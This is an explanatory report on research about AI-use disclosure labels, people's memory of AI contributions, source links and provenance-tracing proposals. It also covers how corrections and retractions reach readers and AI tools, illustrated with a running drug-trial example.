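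## What do readers do with labels and source records?

Many rules about AI use rely on people to remember it. A journal may ask authors to declare AI help with a manuscript they drafted before the rule existed, and a court may ask a lawyer which parts of a months-old filing came from an AI system. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can answer such questions after only a week.

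### Remembering what came from AI

The 184 participants, from the US and the UK, each came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote one sentence about every idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in all four combinations. About six days later, they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognized, they said whether the idea was their own or came with AI support, then did the same for the wording.

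The table shows the estimated probability of a correct answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Participants were worst at remembering the source of ideas that came from the chatbot but that they had written up alone. They were right less than half the time, so they mostly remembered these ideas as their own. Their average confidence was still 80 out of 100, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

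One likely reason is that the second session showed only the sentences. People who recognize their own sentence may assume the idea behind it was also theirs. This shortcut works only when the idea and the sentence have the same source, which roughly fits the table. Finished articles can lead to the same mistake, because readers and writers can see the wording but not where the ideas came from.

The nurse in the drug example, who rewrote the AI summary from scratch, might say in good faith a week later that AI had nothing to do with the sentence. Memory is therefore least reliable when rewriting has also removed any watermark.

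Participants also made the opposite mistake, crediting AI with about a third of their own ideas when the chatbot had written the sentence. Asking people afterwards would therefore produce false disclosures as well as missing ones, even if everyone answered honestly.

A record made at the time avoids this problem. Zindulka and colleagues recommend automatic logs and revision histories that show which passages came from AI and where the ideas originated. Participants in their study couldn't look at their old chats. Many people could in practice, but they would then be relying on a record. Even a complete log can't show how a chatbot's suggestion changed a writer's thinking.

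### Noticing a label and remembering it

Even when a writer discloses the use of AI, the label may not affect readers. Experiments have found different results for whether readers notice the label, believe the content less, find it less persuasive or decide not to share it.

People usually accept a label that an experimenter shows them directly. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Of those told that an expert AI model had written it, 94.6% believed this. In the group without a label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

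A label on a news page may make less of an impression. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label. Participants were poor at recalling the picture's origin afterwards, and many thought the real photograph was synthetic. The labels did little to correct these mistakes. People who believed the picture was AI-made rated the news outlet lower, even when it was a real photograph.

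### Belief in labeled content

Labels make people somewhat more doubtful. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a version ending with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report. These readers rated the article's accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. They were also less interested in learning more about the policy.

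The effect was smaller among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to be larger. This could mean that labels will matter less as people become more familiar with AI. When the survey took place in mid-2024, about half of the participants who were asked had heard little or nothing about the technology.

A good label would reduce belief in false claims without affecting belief in true ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether labels do this with 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Participants judged social media posts that combined a true or false claim with a real or AI-generated image. Some saw no labels, while others saw "AI-Generated" on the AI images.

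| | AI image, normally labeled | Real image, normally unlabeled |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | People believed it less | People believed it more |
| True claim | People believed it less | No clear change |

Participants seem to have treated the label as a verdict on the claim, although it described only the image. For false claims with AI images, the probability of a correct judgment was 84.9% with a label and 82.1% without one. This small gain came with losses elsewhere. The researchers measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones with this formula:

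```
d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)
```

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who believes 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a d′ of about 0.51, and someone who can't tell true claims from false ones has a d′ of zero. The average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, but a safeguard against misinformation should raise d′. Participants in a group where a third of the posts were mislabeled still relied on the labels.

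Other experiments also found that people consider true content less credible when it has an AI label. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found this for headlines, including human-written ones, and attributed it to readers assuming that AI did all the work. In two experiments with 11,044 people in total, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels on AI images reduced belief in political news posts even when the claims were true.

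According to The Debrief, an experiment with more than 400 people found that AI labels made false science posts more credible and true ones less so. Most other experiments found that labels either reduced belief in false content or had no effect, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Evidence on news text is also limited. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a systematic review, found only ten studies of AI disclosure in journalism, and few of them separate the effect of a label from the effect of naming a human or AI author.

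If AI-written articles contain more errors on average, a reader who knows only that an article is AI-written has a reason to trust it a little less, even if it is true. But the reader would lower their trust by the same amount whether the article was careful or careless.

### Persuasion and sharing

A reader can doubt a text and still find its argument convincing. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, messages about policies moved people's support for them by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Adding an AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Within that interval, the label removed at most about a fifth of the persuasive effect. It also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they intended to share it.

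Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and persuasion. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but didn't change support for universal basic income. Earlier findings are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites work by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label weakened corrections of health misinformation, though strong arguments partly offset this.

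Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure persuasion and what they compare labeled text with. Gallegos and colleagues checked whether people's opinions had changed, which is different from asking how persuasive an argument seems. Most human writing has no label, so the effect of a labeling rule is better measured against unlabeled text than against text labeled as written by a human expert.

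The result from Gallegos and colleagues also has limits. The label described the AI as an "expert," which may have offset some distrust. The researchers also chose policies on which few people had strong views and corrected the messages' factual errors. A label that stopped accurate arguments from persuading people would hardly be a success. Still, the result suggests that a patient may find a confident AI summary about a drug almost as convincing with a label as without one.

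The wording of a label seems to affect people's willingness to share a post. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI images that had circulated online. Every label they tested reduced belief in the posts' claims. "Manipulated" and "False" also made people less willing to share the posts in the first of two experiments, but "AI-Generated" had no significant effect on sharing in either experiment. *From AI labels to trust* likewise found that a label made AI videos seem less authentic without directly changing people's intention to share them.

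However, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels made people less willing to share posts, including true ones. All these studies asked people what they would do and didn't observe what they actually shared. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that people also share posts because the posts are entertaining or personally relevant, so someone may pass on a fake image without believing it.

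### What happens to unlabeled content

Readers who get used to labels may start to take a missing one as a sign that content is authentic. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan report a test of this from April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events had happened. In two of the three groups, half the AI images were labelled.

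On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.09. Seeing labels on some images raised the ratings of unlabeled ones by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and a statistically insignificant 0.011 for unlabeled AI images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports, from its larger experiments, that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic.

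Whether this side effect outweighs the benefit depends on how many fakes have labels. Based on estimates from Pawelczyk and colleagues, the three labeled fakes lost about 0.27 points in total, the three unlabeled fakes gained 0.03, and the six real photographs gained 0.14. Most of the extra trust therefore went to the real photographs. If the effects stayed the same at other labeling rates, labels would increase overall belief in fakes only if platforms labeled fewer than about one in nine fakes. This calculation is rough because the estimate for unlabeled fakes is very uncertain. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms had labeled about a third of the realistic fakes from ordinary users.

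A real photograph with a false caption is a harder problem. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels on other posts made people more likely to believe such captions. Hoaxes written by people, such as the papers about bixonimania, could become more believable in the same way. So could the clinic page, if the clinic had copied AI text that the law didn't require it to label.

### Opening the links

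Unlike labels, source records can give readers a way to check a claim. But people rarely use the links in AI answers. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in about 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary.

More than 1% of people may check a source at some point, because each person makes many searches. Some questions, such as a shop's opening hours, hardly need checking. A click doesn't prove that the person compared the page with the summary. Still, a link that people open so rarely can't prevent many mistakes by itself.

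One click wouldn't be enough in the drug example, because the clinic page repeats the claim in the assistant's answer. The patient would have to continue to the trial report. If one reader in a hundred followed each link, one in 10,000 would get that far. The real share might be higher, since people who open one link are probably more likely to open another. It would be zero if the clinic page had no link to the trial.

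### Showing the evidence for each claim

*PaperTrail* describes a tool meant to make checking easier. The tool splits the AI answer and the source papers into single claims and matches them. The reader can click a claim in the answer to see the corresponding claim and evidence in a paper. The tool also flags answer claims that the papers may not support, and it lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. In the drug example, it could list the finding about adults under 50 as missing from the summary.

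The researchers tested the tool with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of the papers against possible criticism. They used the tool for one text and ordinary source links for the other, and had about 20 minutes for each.

| Measure | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
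|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the AI draft kept (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use (rating) | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The differences in trust and ease of use were statistically significant, but the other two weren't. Participants trusted the model less after seeing the detailed evidence, but they didn't change its text any more than before. More than half mentioned a lack of time, and the tool took about 90 seconds to answer a question. One participant assumed the answers weren't completely accurate but were close enough for the task.

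The measure of editing is also weak because it counts how many words participants changed, not how many errors they corrected. Restoring "under 50" to a 300-word draft would change the score by less than 0.01, although it could be the most important correction in the text. The study therefore shows that participants didn't rewrite more, but they may have made better edits. With only 26 participants, it could also have missed a moderate change in behavior.

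*PaperTrail* cites more encouraging research by Kim and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when given sources they could check. Links and evidence displays can therefore help, but their effect may depend on how much time people have and how much effort checking takes.

### Records that few readers open

Supporters of source records can reply that most readers never need to look at them. If a fact-checker follows the clinic page's sources back to the trial report and gets the page corrected, every later visitor benefits. This argument is convincing for public pages with many readers, but weaker if it assumes that professionals will always check. The NASA participants were experienced researchers and still left most of the AI text unchanged. However, they had an artificial task and a slow tool, and an editor whose name is on an article has more reason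 to be careful.

The argument is weaker for a chatbot's answer to one person. No editor or fact-checker sees the second assistant's answer to the 63-year-old patient, so unless the patient opens the sources, only software can check it in time. Software can also use records that people would find tedious, as Tether does when it follows its links without showing the agent.

*PaperTrail* suggests using its matching method to audit AI systems before anyone relies on them, by checking which relevant claims their answers leave out. An assistant could run a similar check before replying to the patient. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the software found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked, so it would have a good chance of finding the age limit in the trial report. But the assistant would first need a record linking the clinic page and the article to that report.

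## Who would keep the records, and how would a correction reach those who relied on an error?

Someone would have to make the record that links the clinic page and the article to the trial report, store it, and add to it when the investigators publish their correction. Nobody has that job today, but recent proposals would give it to public databases, to publishers, or to the teams who review research. Science has a similar system for papers that journals withdraw, which provides some evidence about which parts of the job are hard.

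### Four designs

The research organization Forethought calls its proposal provenance tracing. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes how it might work:

1. Software splits documents into single claims. It tags each claim with its context, whether it is new or comes from elsewhere, and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion.
2. The software follows each claim's citations back to the original data. Where a document cites nothing, it estimates the probable connections.
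3. It scores the reliability of the sources at each level, taking account of conflicts of interest and of sources that cite each other in a circle.
4. Public databases store the assessments of commonly cited sources, including earlier versions. Users can endorse a single link or object to it.
5. Readers and other programs look up the results.

The clinic page cites nothing, so the software would have to guess its source from the drug's name and the finding. If two trials had tested the drug, it might pick the wrong one.

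In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Goldhaber and Sourbut divide the work into layers. One layer collects observations and records who made them. Another records what evidence each claim rests on and how people have responded to it. In the last layer, each user or application judges the claims in its own way. No central organization has to store everything. They accept that most people usually won't look up a claim's history, but they expect AI assistants to do it. Their own essay illustrates the problem they want to solve, because they state in a footnote that people wrote all of the text and offer only "trust us" as evidence.

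*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that publishers keep the records. Each web page would have a version for AI agents that lists the page's source documents and when the publisher retrieved them. It would also state the level of human involvement, from 0 (AI wrote the page and nobody reviewed it) to 3 (a person wrote it without AI). The publisher would sign these statements using an extension of the C2PA standard. Each source would have its own signed record, so an agent could trace the chain of sources back.

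Agents could then give less weight to a claim whose chain contains only AI-written pages. This check wouldn't catch the error in the drug example, because the clinic page's chain ends in a trial report that people wrote. The age limit disappeared at the one AI-written step in between.

*ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) proposes rules for a narrower task, writing research reviews with help from AI. Every sentence that combines findings must trace back to data or a decision that a person has verified. The team logs the model's version, the prompts and the cases in which people overruled the model, and people make the final decisions. Moghaddam and Alipour refined the rules in consultations with 21 specialists. The consultations could show whether the rules were clear and complete, but not whether reviews that follow them contain fewer errors.

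ARISMA requires the strictest checks for numbers such as sample sizes and effect estimates. It treats the description of a study's population as a lower-risk item, which AI may fill in and a person then quickly verifies. "Adults under 50" would therefore get only a quick check, even though it determines which patients the finding covers.

| | Who links a claim to its sources | Who keeps the links | Who judges reliability |
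|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Software | Public databases | Scoring software, with objections from users |
| Goldhaber and Sourbut | AI tools and contributors | Many separate stores | Each user or application |
| Bandara and colleagues | The publisher | The publisher | Each AI agent |
| Moghaddam and Alipour | The review team | The review team | The review team |

### How science distributes retractions

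When a journal withdraws a paper, it publishes a retraction notice. The publisher can register the notice with Crossref, a nonprofit that keeps records about scholarly publications, but many publishers haven't. The magazine Science Editor reports that Crossref had just under 14,000 registered retractions in September 2023. That month, Crossref (2023) announced that it had acquired a larger database of retractions from Retraction Watch, a blog that investigates them, and made it public.

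According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, the Retraction Watch staff search publishers' websites and scholarly databases for retractions instead of waiting for publishers to report them. They also take reports from the community and update the records every working day. Since early 2025, Crossref has offered these records and the publishers' own notices in one free feed, which other programs can use. Er-Reguyeg explains in *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* that the reference managers Zotero and EndNote warn users when a saved paper has been retracted. Either program would have identified every retracted paper in that study, but few journals ask authors to confirm that they have left such papers out.

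People still cite retracted work even though a public, machine-readable record of retractions exists. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, took a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those works may have been finished before the retraction, because publishing can be slow. Missing records can't explain the result, because the index Gracia used marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted. The 2,210 later citations were very unevenly distributed, with a median of one per paper and 637 for a single paper.

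Retraction reduces citations. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 retracted papers with other papers from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 the year after that. A later citation can be legitimate if it mentions the retraction, but Mohasel Arjomandi cites a 2021 study of biomedical papers in which only 5.4% of the passages citing retracted work mentioned the retraction.

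A correction may not reach readers who rely on old copies. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found a clear retraction label on about 82% of the official versions, but warns that copies in places such as university archives may have none.

In medicine, errors can carry over into treatment advice. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted trials to 847 systematic reviews that had combined their results with those of other trials. They repeated 3,902 of the reviews' calculations without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect reversed in 8.4% of them, and 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance. Sixty-eight of the reviews had seriously distorted conclusions, and 157 guideline documents used evidence from them.

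Many of the reviewers may have done nothing wrong. Half of the trials went unretracted for more than 21 months, so a reviewer could have included one while it still looked sound. Checking sources before publishing a review doesn't catch these cases, so reviewers need to be told about the retraction afterwards and then act on it. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 5% of affected reviews were corrected.

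Following the trials forward also took a lot of work. Thirteen people screened the citations from one search engine, and 60 trained volunteers extracted the reviews' data. A shared record of which trials each review had combined would have made most of this work unnecessary.

### Do AI tools notice?

A language model without web access usually fails to identify retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention online. The models classified 82–88% of these papers as not retracted. In a test on the full text of about 34,000 papers, they made only 55 false claims of retraction.

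Tools with access to the web did better, but still made many mistakes. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools marketed specifically for research didn't answer all five correctly for any paper. When asked for an overview of the subject, the tools presented the retracted paper without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases.

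The researchers collected these answers between June and September 2025, so current tools may do better. In an older comparison, *AI misuse of retracted literature*, ChatGPT-4o based 74 of 93 answers about stem cells on retracted papers, while DeepSeek did so once. But ChatGPT was also the best at finding the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek's low count doesn't show that it recognized retractions.

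Training data are one possible cause. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. The collection contains no mention of the retraction for 79% of them.

Gracia also studied corrections to EU laws, which are closer to the drug example because the original text remains available after the correction. At least 124 of the corrected errors still appeared on web pages, 113 of them on sites other than the EU's. Gracia then gave five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages side by side. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each version had its date and a label showing which was the correction, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and the four larger models 99–100%.

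The labels made the task easy, as a correction notice is meant to do. The result suggests that a capable model can use a correction if the notice arrives with the text. The study's weaknesses include several failed quality checks and heavy reliance on one AI model to read and judge the material. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops related tools.

### Where the drug-trial correction stops

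The investigators in the drug example correct their report rather than retract it. This makes the notice easier to miss, because the Retraction Watch database covers corrections less fully than retractions. The table traces the notice from the journal to the patient under current arrangements.

| Step | Record that could carry the correction | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Journal to public database | The publisher's notice | Arrives if the publisher registers it |
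| Database to researchers | The trial report's identifier | Reaches those whose software checks for corrections |
| Trial report to AI summary | The first assistant's private log, if it exists | Stops |
| AI summary to clinic page and article | None | Nothing to pass on |
| Clinic page and article to second assistant | The assistant's retrieval log | Would work if either page had changed |
| Second assistant to patient | The saved conversation | Would work if the provider rechecked old answers |

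The correction stops at the AI summary because the database identifies the trial report by a number that appears neither in the summary nor in anything copied from it. A log at the far end of the chain doesn't help, because the second assistant would be monitoring two pages that never change.

If the clinic declared its sources as Bandara and colleagues propose, its page would link to the summary. The first assistant would also have to publish a record linking the summary to the trial report. Software could then flag the clinic page for rechecking, much as Tether withdraws a stored verdict. Someone at the clinic would still have to read the report. The correction concerns a mistake in the analysis, so the clinic could update the result and leave out the age limit again.

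It is also unclear who would do this work. Mo and colleagues argue that it now falls mostly on the people who write reviews, who often lack the tools and training for it. They propose dividing it among databases, publishers, reviewers and the organizations that issue guidelines. Those organizations would need a procedure for updating their advice. There is no such procedure for a clinic's website or for a journalist who has moved on to another story.

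### Hidden and false sources

A publisher can leave embarrassing sources off its list. The clinic might declare that a member of staff wrote its page from the trial report, without mentioning the AI summary. This false history would look better than the true one because it shows a person working directly from the trial report.

Bandara and colleagues accept that a signature can't make a publisher honest. It does show who made a false statement. If a publisher lies systematically, the operators of the signing system can revoke its key so that agents stop trusting its pages. This should deter publishers with a reputation to lose, but someone has to discover the lie first. A false source is easier to discover than a missing one, because a checker can open it and see that it doesn't support the claim.

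In systems that anyone can edit, Goldhaber and Sourbut expect some contributors to omit sources or point to the wrong ones. They suggest that institutions similar to public libraries could each maintain the records on certain topics and let the public dispute the entries. Alternatively, anyone could add a competing record, and users would filter the records by who had endorsed them. The second option needs reliable identities, because otherwise one person could endorse the same false record from many accounts, which is known as a Sybil attack.

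Some AI systems may not provide any sources. Forethought suggests giving their answers little trust, as weak sources, which would give AI companies a reason to make answers easier to check. This is a sensible default for a claim about a drug, but it could also encourage companies to attach citations that had no influence on the answer. The second assistant has two citations for its claim, and the invented eye condition bixonimania had several papers behind it. The rule therefore works only if someone also checks what the sources support and where they came from. It would also give little trust to a correct answer that a model had learned from thousands of documents, so a low score should mean that the claim is unverified, not that it is probably false.

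### Confidential sources and private readers

Records of ancestry can reveal things people have good reason to keep private. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* raises the option of letting search engines index the answers of free AI models. A reader could then highlight a sentence and see whether an AI system had produced the same words. This would probably identify the clinic's sentence as AI output, because the clinic copied it exactly. But like the logs that the EU's Code allows, the index would leave out the trial report the user supplied.

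The proposal would remove personal details from the answers, but someone might still work out who the user was and what they had asked. Requiring users to opt in would protect them better but leave large gaps in the index. Companies also worry that competitors would use the published answers to improve their own models.

Moghaddam and Alipour face the same conflict on a smaller scale. They want review teams to publish prompts and logs, but only as far as law and ethics allow. They also advise against giving unpublished manuscripts or confidential peer reviews to outside AI services unless the team has confirmed that this is allowed. As a result, there may be a complete record that outsiders can't inspect.

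A correction could reach the people who relied on an error without the journal learning who they are. In the drug example, a list of those people would be a list of people who probably have a particular illness. The provider of the second assistant could instead download new correction notices every day, compare them with the sources used in saved conversations, and put a warning in the patient's chat. The provider would have to keep the conversation, though, so a patient who deleted it for privacy wouldn't get the warning.

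Sometimes a reader only needs to know whether two reports have separate sources, not who they are. Suppose two newspapers each quote an unnamed official. If it is the same official, their agreement is much weaker evidence, but neither newspaper can name its source to settle the question. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection lets two parties find the items that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Some versions reveal only how many items match. The newspapers could run one of these versions on their lists of sources and publish the number.

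Publishing a hash of each name would be simpler but unsafe, since anyone could hash the names of every official in a ministry and look for a match. Private set intersection has its own limits:

- If each newspaper has only one source and the lists match, each learns the other's source.
- A newspaper could leave a source off its list, and the two lists might write the same name differently.
- Two different officials might both have relied on one memo. To detect this, the lists would have to include the original evidence and not just the people who passed it on.

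Goldhaber and Sourbut say they are interested in combining privacy with verification but don't describe a method. Even a perfect proof that sources are separate wouldn't rule out an error they share, such as the same faulty blood test used in two trials.

### Who decides what to trust?

If many AI assistants relied on one reliability score, whoever ran it could affect which publications millions of people believed. Crossref largely avoids this problem because it records journals' retractions but doesn't rate papers. Forethought would go further and score sources. It concedes that judgments of credibility are partly subjective, while citations are mostly objective, and suggests that users might be able to customize those judgments.

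Goldhaber and Sourbut would leave such judgments to users and applications from the start. This limits the power of the database's operator, but people could then choose settings that favor sources they already agree with. Most would probably keep the default settings, which the companies that make the assistants would choose.

There is also evidence on whether readers should distrust papers that cite retracted work. Mohasel Arjomandi recorded which of 10.5 million biomedical papers cited retracted work as of January 2024, then checked which of these papers had been retracted by October 2026.

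| Retracted papers in the reference list | Share retracted later |
|---|---|
| None | 0.035% |
| One | 0.27% |
| Two | 0.51% |
| Three or four | 0.83% |

Papers that cited retracted work had about three times the odds of later being retracted as other papers from the same journal and year. But journals later retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, and 84% of the retracted papers hadn't cited any retracted work.

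Some of the other 991 papers may also be unreliable, since journals don't retract every bad paper. Still, a score that strongly penalized papers for their references would lower trust in many papers with no other known problem and miss most of those that journals later retracted. Mo and colleagues warn that wrong flags can damage reputations, especially if they rest on an author's or institution's history. They would use such signals to choose what a person should examine next, and leave the verdict to that person.

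### Errors, costs and partial coverage

Forethought warns that errors can accumulate when AI systems work on each other's results, but gives no estimate of how quickly. Small gaps add up, as they do in Tether's chains of links. A program that found 88% of the relevant claims, as *PaperTrail*'s did, would find the right one in three documents in a row only 68% of the time if its misses were independent. It could also match a claim to the wrong source. A shared database helps because one person's correction of a wrong link reaches every later user, though everyone gets the wrong link until then. ARISMA avoids part of this problem by having people check important items, but that would be far too slow for the whole web.

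Automated checking can be expensive too. Forethought estimates that a related tool, which would flag misleading rhetoric as someone reads, would use three million tokens per hour of reading if it made five model calls per sentence. At 2025 prices, that would cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. A database could spread the cost of analyzing a popular article across thousands of readers. The second assistant's answer has only one reader, so the cost of checking it couldn't be shared this way, although the pages behind it may have many readers.

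A system of records may also be of little use until many organizations join. To find that the clinic page and the article share one source, an assistant needs records from the clinic, the newspaper and the first assistant's provider. If each has a 50% chance of taking part, independently of the others, the chance that all three records exist is one in eight. Cost makes small publishers the least likely to take part, so Bandara and colleagues want publishing platforms such as WordPress and Substack to produce the records automatically.

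Forethought suggests starting with parts that are useful by themselves, such as the scientific literature or collections of documents for AI systems that need highly reliable claims. Retraction Watch is an encouraging precedent. It built a useful database without waiting for publishers to register their notices, which it could do because the notices were already public. But only the first assistant's provider can see the session in which the assistant summarized the trial report, so an independent group could collect every correction notice and still have no record connecting the notice to the clinic page.
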